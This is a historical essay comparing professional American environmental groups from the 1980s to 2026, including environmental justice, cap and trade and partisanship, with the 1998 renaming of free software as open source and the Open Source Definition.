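Some people inside the professional groups shared part of Foreman's worry. Mike Clark, president of the Environmental Policy Institute, warned that a group that stopped answering to local activists would become just another lobbying firm. Brower fought Friends of the Earth's move from San Francisco to Washington for much the same reason, and resigned from its board in 1986.

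### Gottlieb's criticism and the case for the professionals

The historian Robert Gottlieb turned such complaints into a general account of the movement in *Forcing the Spring* (Gottlieb 2005, first published in 1993). The book treats Earth Day as both the culmination of an era of protest and a beginning. For the period after Earth Day, it distinguishes mainstream groups, whose claim to power rested on scientific and legal expertise, from alternative groups that relied on local organising or direct action. Z Magazine quotes Gottlieb's conclusion that mainstream environmentalism became "interest group politics tied to the maintenance of the environmental policy system".

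The radicals of 1970 had wanted to change who made the rules, but an interest group bargains for better results under the existing ones. Once a group's influence depended on its standing with agencies, courts and congressional committees, it had a reason to protect that system, even when the system permitted pollution the group had set out to stop. People also moved between government and the environmental groups. Rupert Cutler, who had overseen the Forest Service under President Carter, became executive director of the Audubon Society in 1980. Gottlieb also complains that the system left out people whose environment was a factory or a poor neighbourhood. Their revolt against the national groups came to a head after 1990.

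Gottlieb's account is less convincing as a story of decline. The Sierra Club was an organisation of hikers before it became a lobby, EDF began with birdwatchers and a lawyer, and neither had ever proposed to remake the economy. The national groups were also divided. In the 1980s, the Sierra Club's members voted to campaign against nuclear war despite the doubts of many senior staff.

Defenders of the professional groups usually credit them with winning the environmental laws and making the government enforce them. Their claim is weakest for the two major laws of 1970. When Nixon signed those, the Sierra Club had one full-time employee in Washington and the NRDC had barely begun, and Rome links the laws to Earth Day and the pressure it put on politicians. The groups have a better claim to the later laws. The Nation, though more excited by local activists, credited Washington's professionals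 with promoting the water pollution laws of 1972 and 1977, the hazardous waste laws of 1976 and 1984 and the Alaska lands law of 1980. The groups have a better claim still to enforcement, which mass demonstrations could hardly have sustained for twenty years.

Expertise gave environmental groups influence over policy, as in the acid rain programme. Congress had been deadlocked on acid rain for more than a decade when, in 1989, the incoming administration of George H. W. Bush asked EDF to help design a solution. The plan, which Congress adopted in 1990, set a falling limit on total sulphur emissions and let companies trade permits. Graff reports that emissions fell faster than expected, at about a tenth of the cost that opponents had predicted. EDF would probably not have been invited if it had still been promising to "sue the bastards". But a permit market is closer to the smokestack filters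 that Hayes had mocked than to his challenge to corporations.

Christopher Bosso's *Environment, Inc.* defends the professional groups more modestly. According to a summary by the bookseller Books on Broad, Bosso holds that these groups, for all their flaws, remain the most consistent advocates of environmental values in a political system built on organised lobbying.

### Whether this was relabeling

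EDF's change of slogan, from "sue the bastards" to "finding the ways that work", fits the definition best because EDF both described itself differently and worked with different people. These included McDonald's, which gave up its foam burger boxes after talks with EDF in the early 1990s. Wurster linked the change to the hiring of economists and to the discovery that it was sometimes easier to change a company than a government rule. The Sierra Club also changed its framing deliberately when it turned to the cost of logging, an argument aimed at congressmen.

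The environmental movement as a whole does not fit the pattern of a movement that changes its name and leaves its radicals behind. Nobody proposed dropping the word "environmental", and no meeting decided to exclude the radicals. But the national groups' agenda left out several radical positions, including Hayes's attack on corporate power and American consumption, the link that many activists had made with the Vietnam War, and Yannacone's claim of a constitutional right. EDF had once made the constitutional claim itself and gave it up. The other positions belonged mainly to people who never ran the national groups, and those groups became the movement's main voice in Washington without ever adopting them.

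Because the professional groups kept the old name, their opponents had no discarded one to attach to them. But the groups could not use a different label to distance themselves from Earth First!, since newspapers called both sides environmentalists. The shared name also made it easier for radicals to return to the professional groups. By 1996 Foreman was on the board of the Sierra Club, whose members voted two to one that year for a proposal to end all commercial logging in the national forests. He opposed the proposal and criticised its supporters for refusing to compromise.

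## 1990 to 2026: what professional environmentalism won and lost

In 1990 Congress adopted the acid rain programme that EDF had helped design, and the national environmental groups had more money than ever. That March, a small organisation in New Mexico accused the groups of racism.

### A letter to the Group of Ten

The Southwest Organizing Project, a community group in Albuquerque, had spent the 1980s registering voters and organising neighbourhoods with polluted land and water. On 16 March 1990 it wrote to the Group of Ten, the alliance of national organisations that had formed to oppose Reagan. According to High Country News, 100 cultural, community and religious leaders signed the letter.

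The signatories complained mainly about accountability. They wrote that the national groups often claimed to represent communities of colour in the Southwest but played "an equal role in the disruption of our communities". In 1987 the Sierra Club and the Wilderness Society had backed a law creating a national monument that included 13,000 acres the Pueblo of Acoma considered ancestral land. The Audubon Society and the Nature Conservancy, which did not belong to the Ten, opposed sheep grazing by a successful Chicano project in one of the poorest parts of the country.

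The letter also named corporations that funded the groups, including Exxon, Dow Chemical, Du Pont and Waste Management, and argued that this money led the groups to pursue a "corporate strategy". Executives from three of those companies had held talks with the Group of Ten a few years earlier. But the signatories gave no sums and did not match companies to groups, so the letter is better evidence that the groups had ties to corporations than that those ties influenced them.

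They asked the groups to stop operating in communities of colour within 60 days, until people from those communities made up 35 to 40 percent of the groups' staff. A contributor to High Country News' *Letter of intent* later insisted that this had not been a "letter of accusation", and that people of colour had wanted environmentalists to join a wider struggle for economic and social justice, rather than give them a place on the environmentalists' agenda. The groups could have met a demand for inclusion by hiring, but joining that struggle would have required them to change their aims.

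The letter became a founding document of the environmental justice movement, which holds that poor and minority communities suffer an unfair share of pollution and should help decide what happens to the places where they live. According to the Southwest Network for Environmental & Economic Justice, the Albuquerque group held a regional meeting of activists of colour in April 1990. The same month, the Los Angeles Times' *Race, Poverty Issues Grow Among Environmentalists* reported that a New Orleans tenants' group had joined others in condemning the "whiteness" of the mainstream movement. These groups confronted local polluters with petitions, rallies and sit-ins.

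The movement began before the letter. The Los Angeles Times (1993) traced its growth partly to a 1987 report on race and toxic waste by the Commission for Racial Justice, a church body. Benjamin Chavis, who wrote the report, signed the 1990 letter and became head of the NAACP in April 1993. In 1994 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to address pollution that fell disproportionately on minority and poor communities.

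The national groups responded by seeking partnerships and recruiting more people of colour, according to High Country News' *The SWOP letter*. A staff member of the National Parks Conservation Association told High Country News that its Washington staff had become more diverse in 2004 and 2005, but its regional staff had not kept pace. In this case the people the professional groups had left out adopted the new name, while the professionals kept the old one.

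### Trade, Congress and money

In 1993 the national groups divided over the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). EDF, the NRDC, the Audubon Society and the National Wildlife Federation supported it after the Clinton administration negotiated a side agreement on the environment. The Sierra Club and Friends of the Earth opposed it, fearing that trade would weaken environmental rules. The two sides lobbied Congress against each other, although groups on both sides had signed one another's press releases in the 1980s.

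The division went beyond trade. In 1996 Mike McCloskey of the Sierra Club told High Country News that the mainstream had split between "the accommodators and those who are standing fast". That October, environmentalists held a party on Capitol Hill to celebrate the end of a hostile Congress. Hippies and a senior Interior Department official came, but EDF and the NRDC were the only groups that did not attend in large numbers.

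Republicans had won control of that Congress in 1994, which exposed a weakness in the professional model. Mike Clark, who had warned in the 1980s that the groups might become ordinary lobbying firms, told High Country News that they had invested "huge amounts of money" in staff with congressional contacts that were now destroyed. The groups turned to local organising, which some local activists resented. Tim Hermach of the Native Forest Council called the national groups "spineless" and thought they were using the grass roots to redeem themselves. The historian Samuel Hays disagreed that the national groups had lost touch, but thought that donations to local causes had limited their growth.

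Even so, most of the money went to large organisations. In *Support Grass-Roots Environmentalists* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2006), the writer Mark Dowie cited the political scientist Christopher Bosso's estimate that about 70 percent of the movement's revenue went to some 25 national groups. Thousands of others competed for the rest. Dowie, who was arguing for more grass-roots funding, blamed foundations for preferring one large cheque to a well-known organisation over ten small ones to groups they would have to monitor. Bosso has generally defended the professional groups.

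Guber and Bosso (2012), in *High Hopes and Bitter Disappointment*, collected the groups' gross revenues, in millions of dollars:

| Group | 2001 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Nature Conservancy | 546.6 | 547.2 |
| Environmental Defense Fund | 42.9 | 134.0 |
| Natural Resources Defense Council | 55.7 | 113.1 |
| Sierra Club | 52.2 | 84.7 |
| National Wildlife Federation | 112.0 | 82.4 |
| Friends of the Earth | 3.8 | 4.9 |
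| Center for Health, Environment and Justice | 1.6 | 1.3 |

EDF, the group most closely associated with business partnerships, tripled its revenue. The Center for Health, Environment and Justice, which helps local people fight toxic waste, had less revenue in 2009 than in 2001. But the Nature Conservancy buys land, so a large share of the movement's total income never paid for advocacy.

### Local groups in North Carolina

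Studies of the national groups reveal little about whether paid staff weaken a local one. To study this, Andrews and Edwards surveyed environmental groups in North Carolina for *The Organizational Structure of Local Environmentalism*. They chose the state because it was close to the national median on measures of environmental policy and conditions. National directories would have missed most of its groups, so they combined 27 sources, including attendance lists from environmental events, and found 738 organisations. They drew a random sample and interviewed one representative of each group for about an hour in 2002 and 2003, with a response rate of 59.1 percent.

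About 42 percent of the groups had no paid staff, 31 percent had both staff and volunteers, and 28 percent had staff but no volunteers. Andrews and Edwards concluded that the mixed groups were the most successful at mobilising people. Their figures support this only weakly, because the mixed groups rated themselves just slightly higher than the fully professional ones, and the mixed groups' lead over the all-volunteer ones was not statistically significant.

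The volunteer groups lobbied less than the professional groups but took more part in party politics, probably because fewer of them had the tax-exempt status that restricts it. They were no more likely to use boycotts or direct action. This counts against the idea that salaries make a local group timid, although a one-time survey cannot show whether groups change after they hire staff.

The survey also found more cohesion than the disputes in Washington would suggest. Ninety percent of the groups considered themselves part of the environmental movement, as did 84 percent of those that never protested. Groups focused on a single city or neighbourhood were more isolated in practice. They belonged to 1.2 coalitions on average, compared with about 2.3 for groups working across a region or the whole state.

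Only 15 groups in the sample had used disruptive tactics such as blocking roads. These groups spoke at official hearings more often than the others and rated their own influence on government more highly. Their leaders may have overestimated that influence, but they evidently saw disruption and official channels as compatible.

### The cap-and-trade campaign

In January 2007 EDF, the NRDC and other groups joined the heads of ten large companies to announce the U.S. Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), the national groups' largest coalition. It sought to limit greenhouse gases through a cap-and-trade system, extending the acid rain programme's tradable permits to those gases. The number of companies later grew to more than two dozen. Each member paid $100,000 a year and sent its chief executive to negotiate a detailed plan.

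Labour unions joined through separate alliances. The Sierra Club and the United Steelworkers helped found the BlueGreen Alliance in 2006 to promote jobs in clean energy. Guber and Bosso point out that these alliances left out critics of free-market capitalism such as Greenpeace. They also avoided debates about consumerism, which tended to put off working-class Americans. A later coalition, Clean Energy Works, brought in Ford, BP and the United Auto Workers. By some estimates, the environmental groups spent nearly $100 million on the campaign. *Naming the Problem*, by the political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013), describes a wider effort that cost far more, since Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection alone had $80 million to $100 million a year.

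The campaign's public language mostly avoided the climate. Its slogan was "Better Jobs, Less Pollution, and More Security", and consultants advised environmentalists to talk about green jobs, public health or foreign oil rather than global warming. Opponents renamed the policy "cap and tax" and claimed it would cost a family up to $3,100 a year. In a May 2009 poll, only 24 percent of respondents said they understood what "cap and trade" meant, so opponents could define it for many of the rest.

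In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed the bill by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favour and 44 Democrats against. The Senate never voted on it. By July 2010 no Republican senator would support any version, and the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up on passing it. An Obama administration official complained that the environmentalists "weren't able to get a single Republican convert".

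### Why the bill failed

Skocpol attributes the failure to the campaign's lack of an organised base outside Washington. According to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013), she told a symposium that year that USCAP concentrated on making deals in Congress and expected its business members to deliver Republican votes. The Rockefeller Family Fund, an environmental donor, commissioned her report, according to the Scholars Strategy Network.

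She compared the campaign with the one for health insurance reform, which Congress passed in March 2010. Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups, spent $47 million over two years, much of it on organising in the states. In January 2010 the Democrats unexpectedly lost a Senate seat in Massachusetts, which left them without the 60 votes they needed to overcome a filibuster, a tactic for blocking bills in the Senate. The coalition gave up the provision it most wanted, a public insurance plan, and pressed wavering Democrats to pass the rest. Nobody did the same for the climate bill when its Senate negotiations faltered that spring.

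Skocpol also found that USCAP's companies had a stronger bargaining position than its environmental groups. A company could negotiate favourable terms inside the partnership while its trade association lobbied against the bill outside. The environmental groups had no such alternative and needed an agreement more, so they kept making concessions, such as free permits for polluters. This is a serious drawback of relying on institutional allies, and it would have existed even if the bill had passed.

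Many campaigners blamed the recession. Skocpol replied that the House passed the climate bill, and Congress passed the health law, during the same recession. Her reply is incomplete, because the health law promised families help with their bills while the climate bill threatened to raise them. Guber and Bosso give the economy more weight, citing Gallup polls in which the share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about global warming fell by 13 percentage points in three years, to 28 percent in March 2010. They also think President Obama was unwilling to spend much political capital on the bill. Skocpol doubts that this mattered, because he had helped round up votes in the House and campaigners for health reform had made almost the same complaint about him.

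The filibuster is harder to dismiss as a reason the cap-and-trade bill failed. Joe Romm, a climate blogger, argued that 51 senators supported the bill and that Obama could have insisted on a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. In Grist's *Learning from the cap and trade debate*, Skocpol answered that more than two dozen Democrats had voted in April 2009 to rule out that procedure for climate legislation.

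Her answer refutes Romm's argument but also weakens her own comparison. The health coalition was pushing Democrats who mostly wanted a law, whereas a climate coalition would have had to move senators from coal and oil states, or Republicans. She accepts that, given the 60-vote rule, the failure was in one respect "quite unsurprising". The Senate insiders she interviewed also dismissed the health coalition's efforts. She has strong evidence that companies could not deliver Republican votes, but weaker evidence that an organised base would have made up for the missing votes.

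### How the environment became a partisan issue

The bill needed Republican support when the parties were already far apart. Skocpol measured the gap with scores from the League of Conservation Voters, which rates members of Congress from 0 to 100 on their environmental votes. The average Democrat scored 24 points higher than the average Republican in 1970 and 29 points higher in 1990. By 2000 the gap was 63.5 points, and by 2010 it was 73.5.

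Jeffrey Heninger's 2024 history, *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?*, blames the partisan split on particular people's choices. His summary, *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, argues that environmentalists and climate scientists allied themselves with Democrats in the 1980s and early 1990s and neglected Republicans who were still receptive. Fossil fuel companies then found Republican allies.

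His polling data is good evidence of when the parties diverged. In 1990 more than 70 percent of each party's supporters thought the government spent too little on the environment. Over the next twenty years Republican support fell steeply, while Democratic support hardly changed. He also compares countries. In a 2021 Pew survey of 17 advanced economies, seven showed no significant difference between left and right in willingness to change how they lived to help the climate, and the American gap was almost twice as large as any other. Some countries with bitter party politics, such as France and South Korea, have little division over the environment, so he concludes that the American outcome was avoidable.

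The narrative centres on Gore, who led congressional hearings on climate research in the 1980s and became Clinton's vice president in 1993. That year the administration proposed an energy tax that included nuclear and hydroelectric power, which emit no carbon dioxide when they run. Congress rejected it, and supporting it hurt some members in the 1994 elections. In 1997 the administration helped to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol, which limited emissions only in developed countries, although the Senate had already unanimously opposed such a treaty. An industry group, the Global Climate Coalition, had been working with conservative think tanks. Most of these think tanks took no public position on climate change until about 1996, so Heninger thinks environmentalists could have won some of them over.

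Critics accept the trend but doubt the explanation. *A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan*, a mock peer review, argues that the history has little evidence about the environmental groups' own choices, as distinct from those of Gore and Clinton, and does not work out what would have happened had the groups acted differently. The reviewer suggests that environmentalists and fossil fuel companies may have been bound to clash once climate policy threatened the companies' profits. The sociologist Riley Dunlap, in WYPR's *Political Polarization and the "Green Scare"*, also emphasises the companies, which funded climate sceptics and think tanks and gave heavily to Republicans in Congress.

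The professional groups' record also counts against Heninger's argument. EDF's director, Fred Krupp, set out a business-friendly environmentalism in the Wall Street Journal in 1986 and then worked with a Republican White House on acid rain. In the 2000s the groups courted the Republican senator John McCain, who sponsored climate bills in 2003 and 2005. "We invested a lot in John McCain," one campaigner told Skocpol, but McCain abandoned them in 2009. Environmentalists did not pursue only Democrats, and courting Republicans did not keep the party from turning against them, though Heninger could reply that by the time they courted McCain it was too late.

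By 2010 environmental groups were part of the Democratic coalition but had little control over it. Guber and Bosso describe how the League of Conservation Voters campaigned against Blanche Lincoln, a Democratic senator from Arkansas who had abandoned cap and trade. She lost to a Republican who had voted against cap and trade in the House.

### Prices in place of climate

Congress next passed a major climate law in August 2022, and Democrats called it the Inflation Reduction Act. It subsidised wind and solar power and electric cars, but set no limit on emissions. It passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50, with no Republican votes, under the simple-majority procedure that Romm had wanted for the earlier bill. In July 2025 Republicans ended many of its tax credits early, using the same procedure and winning by the same margin. Heninger had warned that policies supported by one party would last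 only as long as that party held power.

The League of Conservation Voters and its allies fought the 2025 repeal partly by arguing that it would raise electricity bills. This put them on the side of lower prices, where their opponents had been in 2009. It also committed them to an argument that works only where clean power is cheaper.

The large groups were also struggling internally. In August 2025 the Sierra Club's board dismissed its executive director, Ben Jealous, a former head of the NAACP, after layoffs and disputes with staff. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for its climate rules. The Sierra Club, EDF and the NRDC were among the groups that sued to restore it.

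## 1983 to 1998: from free software to open source

The programmers who adopted "open source" in 1998 replaced their movement's name and argument within a few weeks, but left the software and the rules for sharing it almost unchanged. American environmental groups, by contrast, kept their movement's name while their staff, tactics and arguments changed.

### Stallman's free software

When Richard Stallman joined MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1971, its programmers shared their source code, the text that programmers write and edit to make a program. Anyone who saw an unfamiliar program could ask to read its code and reuse parts of it. Stallman recalls in *The GNU Project* that this ended in the early 1980s. A company called Symbolics hired away nearly all of the lab's programmers in 1981, and a year later the administrators bought a new computer and chose an operating system that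 its users could not share. Users of the newer machines of the time had to sign a nondisclosure agreement just to get a working copy of the operating system. Stallman already resented such agreements, because someone who had signed one had refused to give him the code that controlled the lab's printer.

On 27 September 1983, Stallman announced that he would write a replacement for Unix, a widely used operating system, and call it GNU, for "GNU's Not Unix". He argued that the golden rule required him to share any program he liked with other people who liked it. In *Initial Announcement*, Stallman (1983) also promised to "give it away free" to everyone who could use it. He later added a footnote calling this wording careless. He had meant that nobody should have to pay for permission to use GNU, but readers often thought he meant that copies should cost little or nothing.

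Stallman left his job at MIT in January 1984 so that the university could not claim his work. He supported himself partly by selling tapes of his text editor, Emacs, for $150 each, and in 1985 he founded the Free Software Foundation, a charity, to pay for more programming. Selling copies did not conflict with his principles. In the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, a program counts as free if its users have four freedoms:

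- Freedom 0: to run the program for any purpose.
- Freedom 1: to study how it works and change it.
- Freedom 2: to redistribute copies.
- Freedom 3: to distribute changed versions.

Users need the source code to exercise freedoms 1 and 3, so free software must include it. The numbering starts at zero because there were originally three freedoms, and the project later put the freedom to run the program before them because it considered it more basic. Software whose licence forbids commercial use is not free software. Stallman objected to companies keeping code closed, but he wished success to any business that respected its users' freedom.

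### How copyleft works

An author who wants everyone to share a program can't ensure this by putting it in the public domain, because anyone could make a few changes and sell the result with its code closed. A permissive licence, which lets anyone reuse code on very light conditions, allows the same thing. Stallman's example is the X Window System, software for displaying windows on a screen, which MIT released under such a licence. Several computer makers added it to their own versions of Unix, supplied it without source code and made customers sign the usual nondisclosure agreement. As a result, most people who used the program had a closed copy, even though MIT had released it as free software.

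Copyleft uses copyright to close this gap. The author keeps the copyright, so nobody else may copy or distribute the program without permission. The author gives everyone permission to run, copy, change and distribute it, on condition that any version they pass on carries the same terms. A company that distributes a closed version breaks the condition and loses that permission. The condition also covers larger programs that incorporate the code, since a company could otherwise build a free program into a closed one. It does not apply to changes that people make for their own use. Stallman wrote these terms into the GNU General Public License, or GPL.

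Copyleft also let programmers who had improved a GNU program at work explain to their employers that the company could not legally distribute the improved version as a closed product. According to the GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?*, employers usually chose to release the work rather than throw it away, and the GNU C++ compiler exists only because of this. The GNU Project prefers copyleft but accepts programs under permissive licences as free software, so the movement never required its members to use its strongest legal tool.

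### Netscape and the essay that impressed it

By the early 1990s the GNU Project had written most of an operating system but had no working kernel, the core program that controls the machine. Linux, which Linus Torvalds had started and volunteers around the world were improving, supplied one. Its success puzzled Eric Raymond, who had been writing free software since before Stallman's foundation existed. Brooks's Law, an old rule in software engineering, predicts that the work done grows in proportion to the number of programmers, while complexity and bugs grow with the square of that number. By that rule, a project with thousands of contributors should have been a mess.

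Raymond's essay "The Cathedral and the Bazaar" presented open collaboration as a better way to make software, chiefly because so many people check the code. He first gave it as a full talk in May 1997 and repeated it later that year at a conference run by the publisher Tim O'Reilly. The argument that later accompanied the name "open source" therefore had an audience some months before the name existed. Raymond (1999) recalls in *The Revenge of the Hackers* that people from Netscape heard the second talk.

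On 22 January 1998 Netscape, which was losing its browser market to Microsoft, made its browser free of charge and promised to publish the source code of the next version. The press release, reproduced in *Anyone remember this?* (Baker, 2008), gives the commercial reasons. Netscape expected thousands of outside programmers to improve the browser, and hoped that more users would help it sell software and services to businesses. In the release, Netscape promised a licence "building on the heritage" of the GPL, but mostly used the word "free" to refer to price.

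Sales of the browser and related programs brought in about 45 percent of Netscape's revenue in the last quarter of 1996 and about 13 percent a year later, according to the company's own figures. By January 1998 the company had much less to lose by giving the browser away. Raymond later wrote that income from the browser had never been more than a small part of Netscape's revenue, but that is inconsistent with the 1996 figure.

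Netscape's chief executive, Jim Barksdale, told reporters that Raymond's work had been a "fundamental inspiration". Raymond offered to help with the licence and flew to California at the company's request. He insisted that the licence meet the standards of Debian, a volunteer project that distributed a version of Linux made entirely of free software, according to *The Open Source Definition* (Perens, 1999). Raymond explained in *Helping Netscape Make History* (1998) that he charged nothing because he thought that if Netscape failed, it could be more than a decade before American companies tried the free software model again.

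### A term dropped into conversation

Christine Peterson was executive director of the Foresight Institute, a think tank concerned with nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. In late 1997 the institute held weekly meetings about computer security, which it hoped free software would improve. Peterson recalls that people at these meetings already wanted a new term, because explaining that "free" meant freedom, not free beer, moved the discussion from software to price.

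Raymond worked from the institute's office during his visit. When he finished a telephone call with Netscape staff, Peterson asked to speak to them, and they agreed in principle that the software needed another name. Later that week she thought of "open source software" and tried it on at least four people. Three liked it, but a friend in marketing objected that people had already overused the word "open". Peterson thought he was right but had nothing better.

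Peterson was not the first to put the words "open source" together. A reader's comment under her article cites a 1996 announcement by the software company Caldera of an "Open Source Code Model for DOS". Peterson says she knew of no confirmed earlier use for software, and the announcement did not lead other projects to adopt the term.

The meeting that adopted "open source" took place at VA Research, a company that sold Linux computers. It dealt mainly with which companies to approach, and only about a tenth of Peterson's notes concern the name. Peterson did not propose the term because she was not a programmer and felt that her opinion would count for little. Todd Anderson, a Linux programmer who liked the term, did not propose it either, but he used it in a sentence about something else. Nobody reacted, but a few minutes later another person used it too, apparently without noticing. Near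 the end, the group turned to terminology, and Raymond listed "free software", "open source" and "sourceware" as the main options. Anderson argued for "open source", Raymond supported him, and the others went along.

Peterson dates this meeting to 5 February 1998 and Raymond to 3 February, but Peterson's date is more likely. *Open Source Software* (Choate, 1998), a message forwarded to a mailing list on 10 February, contains a copy of the web page on which Raymond announced the change. The page dates the naming session to the day after his meeting with Netscape, followed by "Feb 5th" in brackets. The bracketed date could refer to either meeting, so the naming session took place on 5 or 6 February, not 3 February. The dates Raymond gave later are also unreliable, since he moved the April summit to March.

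On the page, under the heading "Goodbye, 'free software'; hello, 'open source'", Raymond asked people to replace the old term everywhere and to explain publicly why. By then Torvalds had approved the new name, and Stallman had said he would use it, though not exclusively, if its definition was no weaker than Debian's.

### The summit changes its name

Tim O'Reilly had meanwhile invited the developers of well-known programs to a meeting in Palo Alto on 7 April. O'Reilly's *Freeware Leaders Meet in First-Ever Summit* (1998) announced it on 1 April as the "Freeware Summit". Stallman was not on the list of attendees.

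Guido van Rossum, the creator of the programming language Python, described the discussion of names three days afterwards in *Open Source Summit Trip Report* (van Rossum, 1998). He reported that O'Reilly took a straw poll in which "free software" and "freeware" got almost no support, while "open source" tied with "sourceware", a term used by Cygnus, a company that sold support for GNU programs. But Raymond (1998), in *Open Source Summit*, reported that the group had voted and agreed on "Open Source". Van Rossum is the better witness on this point because he had doubts about both names and because the organisers' own press release of 14 April recommended the two together.

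Accounts of the meeting soon left out the tie. One participant recalled, in a comment under Peterson's article, asking the hotel to change the sign to "Open Source Summit" before that afternoon's press conference. InternetNews still headed its report the next day *Open Minds Meet at Freeware Summit*, but the press release a week later used the new title. About seven months after the meeting, O'Reilly (1998) advertised a conference by claiming that the leaders had agreed to adopt "Eric Raymond's term", leaving out both "sourceware" and Peterson.

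Van Rossum also recorded a private discussion in which O'Reilly asked each programmer why they had made their source code available. To van Rossum's surprise, many said it was the right thing to do. The group then settled on two main advantages to explain why the method worked: it made software reliable, because many people reviewed the code, and it gave users flexibility. The press release kept to practical advantages like these. Many of the programmers therefore still believed in the moral argument but chose not to use it with reporters.

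### Price or politics

The people who made the change give different reasons for it, and Raymond's own explanation became more political over time. By April 1998, when Leonard interviewed him for the online magazine Salon in *Let my software go!*, Raymond was naming Stallman as part of the problem.

| Account | When | What was wrong with "free software" |
|---|---|---|
| Raymond's web page, copied by Choate | February 1998 | The word "free" was ambiguous, and the term made "corporate types nervous" |
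| Raymond to Leonard | April 1998 | Nobody knew what "free" meant, and people who thought they did tied it to ideology and to Stallman |
| Raymond, in his history of the campaign | January 1999 | Ambiguity did part of the damage, but most came from association with communism and hostility to intellectual property |
| Perens, in his essay on the definition | January 1999 | Raymond feared that Stallman's talk of freedom put off conservative business people. Perens himself stressed the confusion over price |
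| Peterson | Written 2006, published 2018 | Newcomers thought the term was about price. Its political connotations were not the problem |

Much of the disagreement comes from the accounts describing different people and meetings. Peterson's remark that nobody raised political issues is about the discussions at Foresight, which began before Netscape's announcement and before Raymond arrived. Raymond had come to help Netscape plan its release and was already thinking about how to persuade other large companies to accept free software. He later said he had kept quiet about planning a marketing campaign because "marketing" was a bad word among programmers. Peterson could therefore have attended the meeting without hearing Raymond's main reason.

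His claim that politics did most of the damage is weaker as evidence because he made it a year after the event. In February 1998 he listed the two problems without ranking them and did not mention communism. He also offered no survey of managers and no example of a company that had refused free software because of its politics. Perens gives him indirect support, recalling in Datamation's *Open source turns 10* that the movement had not had "any business person other than Netscape taking us seriously". But this does not show whether the others disliked the ideology, misunderstood the word or distrusted programs written by volunteers.

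The campaign's conduct is better evidence of its motive. Confusion over price may be why people at Foresight wanted a new word, but it can't explain why the campaign also changed its argument, because a clearer word for freedom would have fixed the confusion. Raymond told Leonard that "ideology is just a handicap" and that the movement should argue from economics, development methods and expected return. He conceded in 1999 that the Free Software Foundation did not oppose all intellectual property and was not exactly communist, but he thought its real position "didn't matter" because managers and the trade press believed otherwise.

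The new word was also ambiguous. At the April summit the programmers defined open source software as software whose source code is available, so that users can adapt it. This definition left out the right to pass on copies. A company could publish its code, forbid anyone to share it, and still claim that its software was "open" in the ordinary sense.

### Raymond's plan

Raymond thought free software had lost for twenty years because its supporters worked from the bottom up. Engineers who liked Unix had tried to persuade their bosses with rational arguments and had lost to better-marketed products. Netscape had decided to release its source code because its chief executive saw the value of the idea and imposed it on everyone below him. The campaign would therefore approach executives directly.

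Raymond's own account of Netscape fits this theory badly. Early in the company's internal debate, employees had proposed opening the code, and his essay helped them make the case. He also reported their relief that business had become bad enough to justify what they had wanted to do all along. Barksdale made the decision, but the idea seems to have come from employees, and competition from Microsoft did much to persuade the company to adopt it.

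The plan had five other parts. Linux would be the main example, since it had the best-known name and the most developers. The campaign would target the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, because they held a great deal of money in a few places and the software industry largely did what they wanted. To reach their executives, it would court the publications they read: the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal, the Economist, Forbes and Barron's. Programmers would have to learn to make the same case, because a few good ambassadors could achieve little if everyone else's arguments put managers off. Finally, a legally protected mark would stop Microsoft or another large vendor from applying the new name to something else.

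In Linux Journal, Raymond asked readers to get him meetings with their chief executives. He planned to ask each one whether the company had any bigger problem than Microsoft crushing it within five years, and then to offer a way of changing the rules. He would start with hardware makers, which sold devices and regarded the accompanying software as a cost. They could let outsiders help write that software without giving up anything they sold, so they had the least reason to object to free software.

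Raymond also made himself the campaign's public face because he believed reporters ignore ideas that have no personality attached. He estimated that about a third of the articles on the subject over the next ten months quoted him. Some programmers called him an egotist. He thought most were easy to persuade, and he found "pent-up demand" for a message less doctrinaire than the Free Software Foundation's. Perens remembered more resistance, including from Linux users who simply preferred the old name.

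Netscape released its code on 31 March 1998. In *Phases of the Campaign*, Raymond writes that he then worried the company would look like an isolated case until others joined it. Corel announced a Linux-based computer in May, and the database companies Oracle and Informix announced Linux versions of their products in July. Articles in The Economist and Forbes followed. These were the kind of allies Raymond had aimed for. But the companies were endorsing Linux, which had been improving for years, and some of them had the same reason as Netscape to want a rival to Microsoft.

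The environmental groups' campaign for cap and trade also approached chief executives before the public, but it failed because it lacked the votes in the Senate. Raymond's plan did not depend on a vote, since a company could adopt Linux without waiting for Congress, its competitors or its customers to agree. Each executive he won over therefore helped, even if no others followed.

### The same rules under a new title

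Raymond needed a definition to keep vendors from using "open source" to mean whatever they wanted, and Perens already had one. In 1997 Perens led Debian, whose developers kept asking which licences were free enough for their system. Another developer had accused the rival distributor Red Hat of never stating its obligations to the community. Perens drafted a social contract for Debian and guidelines for judging licences, revised them with the other developers for about a month, and announced them as policy that July.

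In February 1998 he proposed using the guidelines as the Open Source Definition. In a later account, Perens wrote that he changed nothing except the references to Debian. The Open Source Initiative kept a change log in which the first version differs from the guidelines only in the licences listed as examples. The rules correspond closely to the four freedoms:

| Free software | Open Source Definition, version 1.0 |
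|---|---|
| Run the program for any purpose | The licence may not discriminate against people, groups or fields of work |
| Study and change it | The program must include its source code, and the licence must allow changes |
| Redistribute copies | The licence may not stop anyone selling or giving away the program as part of a larger collection, or charge a royalty |
| Distribute changed versions | The licence must allow this on the same terms as the original, though it may ask for the changes as separate files |

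The remaining clauses prevent evasion. The rights must pass to each new recipient without another agreement and must not depend on getting the program from a particular distributor. The license must not impose conditions on unrelated programs sold on the same disc.

The ban on discrimination applied to good causes as well as bad ones. In his commentary on the clauses, Perens cites a University of California licence that had barred the South African police from using a circuit-design program. He sympathised with the aim under apartheid but ruled such terms out, and added that the same program must be available to both an abortion clinic and its opponents. Freedom 0 has the same consequence, so the definition kept a principle that some people in both the free software and open source camps disliked.

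The definition also covered both copyleft and permissive licences. Under it, a licence must allow people to distribute changed versions on the original terms, but need not require them to. Stallman's movement also accepted both kinds but urged programmers to choose copyleft, advice that Perens's rules did not include.

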